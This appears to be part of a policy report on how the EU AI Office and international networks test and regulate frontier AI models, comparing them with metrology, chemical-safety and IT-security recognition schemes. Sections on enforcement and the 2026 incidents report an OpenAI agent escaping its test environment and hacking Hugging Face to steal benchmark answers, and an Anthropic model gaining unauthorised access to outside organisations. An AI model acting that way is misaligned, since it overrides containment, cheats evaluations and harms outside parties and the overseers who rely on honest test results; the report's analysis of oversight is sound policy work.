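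Developers report their results to the AI Office, together with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a broken test environment spoiled 10% of the runs, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of five samples came from a spoiled run. But the Office can ask for more samples, and developers that sign the Code agree to provide them.

The Code makes methods more alike without prescribing a single procedure. Two developers can follow it while using different benchmarks, numbers of attempts and judge models. Each could reproduce its own score, but nobody could tell from the scores which model was more dangerous. Developers also define their own risk levels and decide which ones are acceptable, so the Code does even less to make verdicts consistent. One advantage the Office has over any single institute in the Network is that it receives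 reports from many developers and can ask why their methods differ.

The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and calls Meta the most prominent company that did not sign. The original Act allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, but the Digital Omnibus removed that option. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate, and following one does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act.

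### The first months of enforcement

The obligations for developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have another year to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and says it may use formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

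The Office used the first of those powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026), and some concerned copyright instead of safety.

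The timing was partly due to incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, says the Office asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

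Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release. If courts read that exclusion broadly, the Office's right of access would be weakest before release, when finding a danger is most useful.

By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to go beyond information requests. They point out that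 the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and call for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results. The Commission has not announced any evaluation under its new powers.

### Thirty-six staff and a list of contractors

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is roughly one person for each company that received an information request, although many of those companies do not develop models with systemic risk. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, and it does not have a law to enforce. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

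The Digital Omnibus added a requirement that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", and its preamble specifies that these include enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither gives a number, and funding still depends on the EU's normal budget process.

The Office buys much of its expertise from contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for €9 million of technical help, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of the six contracts cover specific risks, including hacking and loss of control. According to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the contractors organise workshops to model each risk and propose thresholds, and build evaluation tools that only the Commission can use.

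FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the group working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group will also assess advanced models for the Office. One of its partners, SecureBio, develops the biological tests and had already won a contract for similar work from US CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). The British institute also pays for external evaluations, and valued a contract to administer its fund for them at £2.3 million (AISI, 2025).

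Contractors who understand dangerous capabilities are scarce, and developers want to hire them too. When the Commission appoints an expert for a formal evaluation, it must consider the expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The rules do not automatically disqualify an expert who had such a contract, which is probably sensible, because a strict ban might leave very few candidates.

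The scientific panel gives the Office another source of expertise. It has 60 independent members and first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise it on subjects including model testing.

The Office has substantial legal powers but little public record as an evaluator, so outsiders cannot yet judge how good its tests are. It helped run the hacking tests in the Network's 2025 agent exercise, but it does not appear to have published its own evaluation of a named model, of the kind the British and American institutes published for GLM-5.2.

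### What a single evaluator can and cannot settle

Under the Act, a German authority cannot recall a general-purpose model that the French authority considers safe, because neither has the power to recall it. Developers get one decision on each model for the whole EU, much as credit rating agencies have a single supervisor in ESMA.

National authorities can still disagree about systems that other companies build on the same model. The French government also takes part in the Network in its own right, and the Commission's exclusive power to enforce the rules doesn't stop the French institute from testing a model voluntarily. The institute's score might differ from the AI Office's, but only the Office's score could lead to a recall.

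Having one evaluator also makes errors harder to notice. Suppose each evaluation has a 10% chance of containing a serious hidden error. A single evaluator would get one in ten results badly wrong, with no second result to raise doubts. If two evaluators tested each model independently, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. Exactly one would be wrong 18% of the time, and the difference between their scores would usually prompt somebody to look for the cause, as it did in the pilot.

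Two institutes that buy tests from the same supplier are less independent than this calculation assumes. If SecureBio made a similar mistake in its work for the EU and the US, the two institutes' results might agree and still be wrong.

Developers provide some check on the Office. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply. The developer receives the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see more. But if the Commission made the developer switch off logging during the test, the developer has no record of its own to compare with the Commission's account.

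A central European evaluator does not make European results consistent with British or American ones. The Office could use different tasks, or reach a different verdict because EU law has its own definition of systemic risk. The Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators abroad under suitable agreements. Neither the British nor the American institute is a regulator, so it is unclear whether that provision would cover the logs needed to explain a difference in results. To make such comparisons, the Office depends on voluntary cooperation as much as the other Network members do.

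### Can the Commission be a neutral evaluator?

The Commission also proposes EU laws, promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade agreements with the US. If it recalled an American model during trade talks, the decision would look political even if the test behind it was sound. It might also hesitate to publish an alarming result about a European company it had supported. In a 2023 position paper, the think tank RCG called for an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, which would coordinate evaluations and assess large-scale risks itself.

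Spain argued at the time, mainly on practical grounds, that the Commission could make better use of scarce resources. There is also a legal argument for keeping the power with the Commission. Under the *Meroni* doctrine, legislators cannot give an agency wide discretion over policy, and deciding how much AI risk the EU should accept requires such discretion. The Commission can exercise it, subject to dismissal by Parliament and review of its fines by the Court of Justice.

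That argument is convincing for the decision to restrict a model but much less so for the measurement. An independent body could run the test and publish the score, and the Commission could then decide how to respond. *Meroni* would be a smaller obstacle, because choosing a prompt or checking a judge model takes technical judgement but does not set economic policy. The Commission could do part of this now by appointing independent experts and publishing their reports, though the rules on evaluations do not oblige it to do either.

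There is little evidence so far of political bias in the Office's work, partly because it has published no evaluations to check. Critics have focused on other weaknesses. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes complaints in October about the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

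## Laboratory networks that agree on results without a central regulator

For decades, governments have routinely relied on measurements and safety tests from foreign laboratories that no common authority controls. They do this in physical measurement, chemical safety and IT security, although they cut back the IT security arrangement in 2014.

### Weighing the same kilogram

Most countries have a national metrology institute, a laboratory that keeps the country's most accurate standards for units such as the kilogram and the volt. Other laboratories calibrate their instruments against those standards. If the French and Japanese standards for the kilogram differ, scales in French and Japanese factories will give different readings for the same object.

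In October 1999 the heads of these measurement laboratories began to sign *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999). The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) had drafted this arrangement under the Metre Convention, an 1875 treaty. The arrangement itself is "not a diplomatic treaty" and creates no obligations in national or international law.

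The laboratories check how closely they agree through key comparisons. A weight might travel from one laboratory to the next, and each weighs it without seeing the others' results. One participant, the pilot laboratory, collects the results and usually calculates a reference value from them. Each laboratory's deviation from that value then goes into a public database, along with its uncertainty. If one laboratory is 10 micrograms above the reference value and another is 15 below, anyone can see that their standards differ by 25 micrograms.

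The CIPM describes the reference value as usually close to the true value, but not necessarily the best approximation of it. Since 2021, laboratories have based the kilogram on a consensus value from such comparisons because their most accurate methods did not agree well enough with one another.

Laboratories cannot compare every kind of measurement this way, so each one also declares what it can measure and how accurately. Laboratories from the same region review the claim and may visit to check it. A joint committee of the regional organisations then analyses the claim before it enters the database, and other laboratories accept certificates that fall within the claim. The director of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), a scientific body, chairs the committee, which decides by consensus. Disputes go first to a technical or regional committee and then to the International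 Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM).

The arrangement covered 38 countries and two international organisations in 1999 and had grown to include 258 laboratories and other institutes by January 2021 (BIPM, *Revised CIPM MRA documents*, 2021). By 2016 the database held almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 declared capabilities (CIPM, *Recommendations from the Working Group*, 2016).

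That record is impressive for a voluntary arrangement, but the laboratories built on earlier work. The 1999 text acknowledged that confidence in measurements already existed "to a large extent", and the first entries drew on comparisons going back to about 1988. The arrangement commits only the laboratories that signed it, so a regulator in the same country may still refuse a foreign certificate.

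### When two results agree

Laboratories often use the E_n score to decide whether two results agree:

E_n = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is the standard uncertainty multiplied by a factor, usually 2, to give a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. In Eurachem's laboratory guide *Understanding PT performance assessment*, x₂ is a reference value, and a laboratory passes if its score is between −1 and 1. Two laboratories can also use the formula to compare their results directly.

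In the Network's pilot, the American and British institutes scored the same model at 96.4 ± 0.5 and 94.8 ± 0.6 on the maths benchmark GSM8K. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes did not define the ± figures, but they are the size of standard errors. Doubling them gives expanded uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.2:

E_n = (96.4 − 94.8) / √(1.0² + 1.2²) = 1.6 / 1.56 ≈ 1.02

The two scores narrowly fail to agree under this rule. Rounding alone could change that conclusion, because the unrounded gap may have been as small as 20 questions, or 1.52 points, which would make E_n 0.97. If the ± figures were already expanded uncertainties, E_n would be 2.05, a clear disagreement.

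The comparison assumes that both institutes used the same questions, which is likely with a standard public test set. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although a question that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the other. Suppose the model answered 31 questions correctly only in the American run and 10 only in the British run. The net difference is 21 questions, or 1.6 points, as before, with a standard error of about √41, or 6.4 questions. Doubling that gives 12.8. The equivalent of E_n is now 21 / 12.8, or about 1.6, so the disagreement is no longer borderline.

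Two institutes can check whether they ran the same test in the same way using only the margin of error for a fixed set of questions, which is narrower than the margin for all similar questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call a model's score on the fixed set its benchmark accuracy and its accuracy on all similar questions its generalized accuracy.

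A laboratory can also pass by declaring a very large uncertainty. On SQuAD2.0, the pilot's reading test, the American and British scores were 9.4 points apart, which gives an E_n of 9.4 / √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 9.4. The value is this high because neither margin covered the choice of prompt. If each institute had declared an expanded uncertainty of 10 points to cover it, E_n would have been 0.66 and the scores would have agreed, but a government would have learned very little about the model from them. The measurement laboratories guard against this by reviewing one another's claimed uncertainties as well as comparing results.

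### Chemical tests that governments must accept

Before a company can sell a new pesticide or industrial chemical, governments usually want to know whether it is poisonous, builds up in fish or persists in soil. If every country demanded its own tests, the company would have to pay for the same experiments many times, and laboratories would kill more animals. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has tried to prevent this duplication since 1981 through a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data.

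The system relies on two sets of rules. A Test Guideline specifies details of the experiment, such as how many animals to use, what doses to give and what to record. The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover planning, record-keeping and archiving, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what the laboratory did. National inspectors visit the laboratories, and teams from other countries periodically check the inspectors' work.

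If a test follows both sets of rules, the other participating governments must accept it "for assessment purposes", according to the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*. Countries outside the OECD can join on the same terms. The inspections matter because laboratories have cheated. In the 1970s American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested products for many large companies, had fabricated some of its data.

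Unlike the measurement arrangement, this one is binding on governments, but it covers only the data. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. The EU, for example, limits any single pesticide in drinking water to 0.1 micrograms per litre, while the American limit for the weedkiller atrazine is 3 micrograms. A sample with 1 microgram of atrazine per litre therefore exceeds the European limit but meets the American one, even if both governments accept the measurement. The EU decided in 2004 to withdraw atrazine because of groundwater contamination, while American farmers were still using it two decades later.

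The OECD's latest estimate, in *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), is that its work on chemicals saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. An earlier estimate, based on data for 2006–08, was about €177 million a year after costs. Both figures are the OECD's assessments of its own work and cover the whole chemicals programme, though Mutual Acceptance of Data accounts for much of the saving.

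The system only covers tests that have a guideline. New guidelines usually take years, partly because several laboratories first try the method on the same chemicals to see whether they get similar results.

### Why security agencies stopped accepting some certificates

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer pays a licensed laboratory to examine the product. A national certification body, often part of a security agency, checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept that certificate.

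Certificates come in seven levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At higher levels, evaluators study the design in more detail and try harder to break in. Members originally recognised one another's certificates up to EAL4, according to atsec (2012), a company that runs such evaluations.

In September 2012 the CCRA Management Committee agreed on a narrower approach, set out in its *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012). Members would still recognise certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, a set of security requirements that government agencies, manufacturers and laboratories write together for one type of product. They would recognise other certificates only up to EAL2. Two countries objected to that limit, but it became part of the new arrangement that members ratified on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary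 by Germany's IT security agency, BSI.

The committee said that the shared profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable. The testing company atsec wrote in a blog post, *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), that the change was made because some countries had apparently stopped trusting other countries' certificates at the higher levels. atsec (2013) blamed this distrust on the lack of clear competence requirements for laboratories and certification bodies, and of procedures for overseeing them. The company had a commercial interest in wide recognition, but its explanation is plausible, because the committee would probably not have made comparable results a goal if it had been satisfied with the existing ones.

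Higher-level evaluations are also harder to compare. At EAL4, evaluators look for weaknesses in a product, and what they find depends on their skill and how long they search. A finding of "no serious weakness" is better evidence of security when it comes from a strong team than from a weak one, but the two certificates look alike. A shared profile reduces this problem by specifying more of the tests, although a laboratory that sticks to the list could miss an attack the list omits.

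Writing the collaborative profiles was slow. In August 2013, atsec counted 119 protection profiles on the official website, none of them collaborative. Meanwhile, a smaller group of European countries continued to recognise one another's certificates at higher levels, including some of the highest for smart cards, under a separate agreement. These countries supervised one another's certification bodies more closely.

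Cyprus joined the wider arrangement in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" member, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Such members accept other members' certificates but don't issue their own. A small AI institute could use other institutes' results in the same way.

### A centre without a regulator

All three arrangements have something at their centre, but none of them has a body that regulates firms.

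| | Physical measurement | Chemical safety | IT security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What members accept | Measurement and calibration certificates | Test data | Security certificates, within limits |
| How they check quality | Comparisons on the same object and peer review | Government inspections of laboratories | National certification bodies check laboratories |
| What is at the centre | The BIPM, which has its own staff and laboratories | The OECD secretariat and a binding duty to accept data | A committee of the members |

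The BIPM and the OECD secretariat mostly do administrative work, such as keeping a database, revising guidelines and arranging reviews. The BIPM cannot order a factory to replace its scales, and the OECD secretariat does not approve pesticides. The AI Network has announced no permanent staff for this kind of administrative work.

Companies also have a strong reason to support these arrangements, because a certificate or test that many countries accept saves them money. AI developers have less incentive while most testing is voluntary, because they can often decline repeated tests they find burdensome.

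### What would work for AI models

An open AI model is in one respect a better object to circulate than a metal weight, because institutes that download it all get the same file and can verify that it hasn't changed. The official copies of the old standard kilogram drifted from the original by around 50 micrograms over about a century. A model on a developer's servers lacks this advantage, because the developer can alter or withdraw it.

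Identical files still don't guarantee identical behaviour. In its report on the pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes listed choices that may affect a score, including hardware and quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Institutes would have to agree on these choices or include their effect in the stated uncertainty.

Unlike a calibrated weight, which stays useful for years, a model's score soon becomes obsolete. Evidence that an institute tests competently lasts longer. Measurement laboratories already rely on this kind of evidence when they use a few comparisons to support thousands of declared capabilities. The inference is riskier in AI because a laboratory that weighs one kilogram accurately can probably weigh the next one too, whereas an institute that graded last year's chatbot well may not know how to get the best performance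 out of this year's hacking agent.

The lack of a reference value is a more serious difference. Nobody knows a model's true hacking ability, so institutes would have to compare their scores with an average, and one error can noticeably shift an average of only a few scores. In the pilot, the mean of the three GSM8K scores was 93.7% before the teams fixed their code and 95.8% afterwards, so Singapore's error alone had moved it by 2.1 points. With ten participants, the same error would have moved it by 0.6 points. Comparing scores with an average would also not reveal a mistake that everyone shares, such as a wrong file name in a common test.

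Organisers could create a known answer for grading, at least, by having experts agree on the correct labels for a set of transcripts. They could then send every institute the same transcripts and see how many each one labels correctly. To test whether institutes can find hidden dangers, they could train a model to have a particular flaw and see which institutes discover it.

Published test questions can leak into a model's training data, whereas a reference weight remains usable after its mass is published. Leaks matter less for comparing evaluators than for comparing models, because a model that developers froze before the questions were published cannot have learned them.

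Institutes still need secret questions to test new models, and that secrecy is hard to reconcile with the measurement laboratories' openness. Institutes that trust one another could run the same secret test and publish only their E_n scores. Outsiders could then see whether the institutes agreed, but could not check why. If the results disagreed, the institutes would still have to show one another their logs to find the cause.

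### Testing the evaluators

Several recent papers argue that AI evaluation needs its own metrology, or science of measurement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and argued that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the field as "a sort of wild-west" of results that nobody can compare, and called for a general theory of measurement. Both are research agendas and do not give institutes a procedure they could adopt now.

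In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that AI evaluators show their skill in proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do. Where possible, organisers would hide the tests in routine work so that evaluators could not take special care over them. The organisers would have to meet ISO/IEC 17043, an international standard for running such schemes fairly and competently.

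Kalkar and colleagues' proposal is mainly for private evaluators, but government institutes could use the same method. California created a system for designating private evaluators in September 2026. Kalkar and colleagues also warn that a competent evaluator may be applying a test that doesn't support its conclusions. For example, ten institutes could all pass a proficiency test on a poor benchmark. They therefore want research bodies or standards agencies to validate the methods separately. They note that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators currently exist. NIST likewise wrote in 2026 that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge".

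The Network has already done part of what a proficiency test requires. UKAS (2026), Britain's accreditation body, defines an interlaboratory comparison as tests by two or more laboratories on the same or similar items under predetermined conditions. The Korea–Singapore exercise fits this definition fairly well, and the pilot fits it loosely. But the institutes did not announce beforehand, in either exercise, how close their scores had to be. Korea and Singapore found Model A fully safe in 57% and 35% of runs, with 110 runs each. That gives an E_n of about 1.7, which would have failed the E_n rule.

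With ten members, the Network could only run small comparisons, but other fields have the same problem. European Accreditation's *Guidelines for the assessment of the appropriateness of small interlaboratory comparisons* (2026) advise accreditors on when to rely on such comparisons. The Network could also begin without a permanent laboratory of its own. Different measurement laboratories pilot different comparisons, and AI institutes could do the same if they were willing to publish disagreements between their results, including those that embarrassed the organiser.

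## Proposals for an international AI testing body, and whether the European precedent supports them

The laboratory networks manage with small central bodies that do not regulate companies. In 2026, governments, researchers and the heads of three AI companies proposed international arrangements for AI, some of which would have much more power than those bodies.

### Two declarations and an open letter

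On 21 September 2026 the President of Finland published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with 22 signatures from the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, probably because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed.

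The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses capability thresholds. This wording commits nobody to creating the institution and leaves open whether it would test models itself or check that others had done so.

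Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta.

The Paris signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which might hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and results. They recognised that existing networks, including the AI Network, can help make methods and results "more comparable and accessible", and they did not propose a new institution.

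Of all the proposals, this one most directly addresses the problem of consistent evaluations. A standard format would show at once that one institute had allowed a single attempt per task and another had allowed three. But the exception for sensitive findings could be large, because the signatories are especially concerned about hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the areas where institutes have the most reason to keep their methods secret. The signatories also set no deadline and did not say who would run the repository.

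Eight of the Network's ten members signed at least one of the two declarations, counting the Commission president's signature for the EU. Only Canada signed both. South Korea and the US signed neither.

On 13 October, between the two declarations, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the body would set standards for containment, which means keeping a model away from outside systems while developers train and test it. It would also keep a register of serious security incidents. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. His argument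 is hardly an objection to a containment standard, which is meant to prevent such failures.

Containment is probably easier to judge consistently than a model's abilities. Two inspectors who check whether a test computer has a working internet connection should reach the same answer.

### Three plans from company leaders

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants the US to create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes that developers at first submit their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, every such model would have to pass them to enter the US market, wherever it came from. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis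 calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wants the body to start work before the end of 2026 and to have mostly independent board members.

Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter. This would keep them difficult, but two models released four months apart might take different tests. The body would have to run older models on each new set of tests to keep scores comparable.

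Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international AI forum in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would set standards, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and make AI available to countries and companies that follow its rules. He models the forum on aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). National regulators apply the financial standards, which are mostly not legally binding, while the IAEA sends its own inspectors to civilian nuclear sites. Altman's forum could therefore be anything from a committee that sets standards to a body that carries out its own inspections.

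OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes making CAISI the US government's main institution for advanced AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary of the same title points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic would give the government that power from the start. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify. Models above a threshold of computing power would undergo mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control and the automation of AI research. A government agency or authorised private firms could run the tests.

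Internationally, however, Amodei's plan is the loosest of the three. He wants a coalition, starting with democracies, in which regulators use compatible standards and each country keeps full authority over its own affairs. Aviation shows that regulators with compatible standards can still reach different verdicts. Countries normally rely heavily on one another's aircraft certificates. But after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the plane before the FAA did, and the European regulator later insisted on its own review.

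Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that all three men want outside testing before release and want the US to set the terms. It also reports that critics worry large companies could handle a complex certification process much more easily than start-ups.

### From a secretariat to inspectors

The smallest step beyond the present Network would be to give it permanent staff. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed this in 2024, along with three tiers of membership. Core members, with established institutes, would vote and lead working groups. Countries that had only begun to work on AI safety would be associates, without a vote. Companies, universities and other organisations could be observers. China could join as an associate, or individual Chinese research centres could be observers.

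IAPS wanted a small secretariat, probably with permanent British and American representatives and one to three others in rotation. It would organise cooperation without becoming a separate centre of power. IAPS advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, partly because a leak could help others copy them.

*Safer together*, a commentary from the think tank The Future Society, compares three ways to host a secretariat. Rotating it among members would share influence but lose experience at every move. Keeping it in one country would be more stable, but other members might suspect bias. Placing it within the UN or the OECD could provide legitimacy and a fair way to share costs, but their procedures might be too slow for AI. The UK's current role as coordinator is closest to the second option, though without shared staff.

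A more centralised design would certify countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for an international organisation that would check governments instead of companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does. ICAO's auditors check whether a national authority has the laws, staff and procedures to inspect airlines' planes, rather than inspecting each plane themselves. An AI auditor might check whether an institute can get access to models, keeps full logs and tests its judge models against human graders. A strict auditor could fail the British institute, despite its large budget, because the institute has no legal right to test a model.

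Belfield's own proposal goes further. An International AI Agency would set standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help more countries benefit from AI. He expects it to grow out of the Network in five stages:

1. The institutes test a new generation of models.
2. They set up permanent ways to share data and test together.
3. Governments agree on standards at AI summits.
4. The agency checks compliance, first from published documents and later through remote monitoring of computer chips.
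5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres.

An auditor could monitor chips remotely by sending a cryptographic puzzle to a random sample of them. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. If a company secretly uses 5% of the chips in a data centre, and none of those chips can answer in time, an auditor who tests 100 chips at random has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them.

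Countries would have a strong reason to join, because participating governments would sell advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Belfield models this on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts trade in nuclear material. Critics of the nuclear comparison say AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that training an advanced model takes huge, expensive data centres, which are easy to find. He acknowledges that his plan would be much less compelling if developers stopped needing so much computing power. He also expects progress to be slow, since the IAEA agreed on its model rules for inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after it was founded.

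### What each design would make consistent

| Design | Methods | Results | Verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present network | More alike if members follow the guidance | Members compare them occasionally | Each government decides |
| Network with a secretariat | Staff could check who follows the guidance | Staff could organise regular comparisons | Each government decides |
| Certified countries | Every country meets minimum requirements | More alike only if auditors require comparisons | Each government decides |
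| Inspecting agency | One procedure for the agency's own tests | One result per model if the agency runs the tests | One verdict only if the agency can block a release |

Certification would do less to make results consistent than it might seem. The Korean and Singaporean institutes would probably both pass an audit of their staff and procedures, yet in their joint exercise they found the same agent fully safe in 35% and 57% of runs. An audit of their manuals alone would not have revealed this difference.

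The inspectors in Belfield's proposed agency could also miss a model's hacking ability, because they would mostly check computing power and security. They could confirm that a company had declared a training run without learning how well the resulting model can hack. He suggests that they might eventually run evaluations inside data centres. The agency would replace several institutes' scores with a single score only if it ran those evaluations, and that score could still be wrong.

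Few of the plans would produce a single verdict. The body Hassabis proposed would, but only for the US market. IAPS thought the Network should not decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is more a question of values than of evidence. The Paris signatories likewise left oversight to national authorities.

### The argument from Europe

The history of securities, telecoms and energy regulation suggests an argument for a strong international body:

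1. Loose networks of European regulators did not produce enough consistency.
2. They failed for reasons that were not peculiar to Europe.
3. The same reasons apply to AI institutes.
4. Therefore AI institutes will need a central body.

The first premise is true of urgent or disputed decisions, such as whether to ban short selling, but less true of methods, some of which spread widely without being mandatory. The second is plausible but hard to test on these three networks, because they are known for having gained stronger central bodies. The third needs more care, because only some of the causes of European centralisation are present in AI.

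**Conflicting interests.** Guidelines worked badly in Europe when a common rule would have cost some members money. An AI institute loses very little by adopting a common judge model or number of attempts, so members should be able to agree on such methods. Access to models is harder to agree on, because testing a model first gives a government a security advantage. Governments may also disagree over verdicts if one of them has a large developer at home.

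The Network clearly has too few staff, since it has even fewer shared staff than the early European committees had. This is an argument for a secretariat rather than a regulator.

**Effects across borders** are at least as strong in AI as in energy, because developers sell largely the same models around the world. But AI developers and their computers are much more concentrated than European power companies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Most governments would therefore gain influence over foreign companies from a central body, while the US would mainly give up control over its own. Germany was in a similar position when it tried to keep ESMA from supervising Deutsche Börse,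 but Germany could not exclude ESMA from its market.

The incidents in the summer of 2026 alarmed governments, as the financial crisis had in 2008. Fortune (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to steal the answers to a hacking benchmark on which OpenAI was testing them. Hugging Face detected it days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests. The break-in was a failure of containment and monitoring, not a result of two institutes giving the same model different scores, so it supports the researchers' proposal more directly than it supports a central evaluator.

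In Europe, the institution that wanted the power was the Commission, which had the right to propose laws. In AI, several governments and organisations want to lead, but none has comparable authority. Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20. China is setting up an organisation of its own, and Altman wants the US to lead. Even the Commission has sent mixed signals. Its president signed the Call for Control, but a few weeks later its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

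The third premise is therefore only partly true. The lack of staff and the cross-border effects are clearly real, but interests conflict much more over access and verdicts than over methods. This supports a permanent centre that organises comparisons and helps explain differences, but gives much less support to a body that decides which models companies may release.

### No world legislature

Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that a central body was needed, not that anyone could create one.

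ESMA and ACER got their powers from EU laws that bind governments whether or not they voted for them. The UK challenged ESMA's power to restrict short selling, lost, and remained subject to it. An international treaty normally binds only the countries that join, and they can usually leave. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The UN Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the US and China can each veto a resolution.

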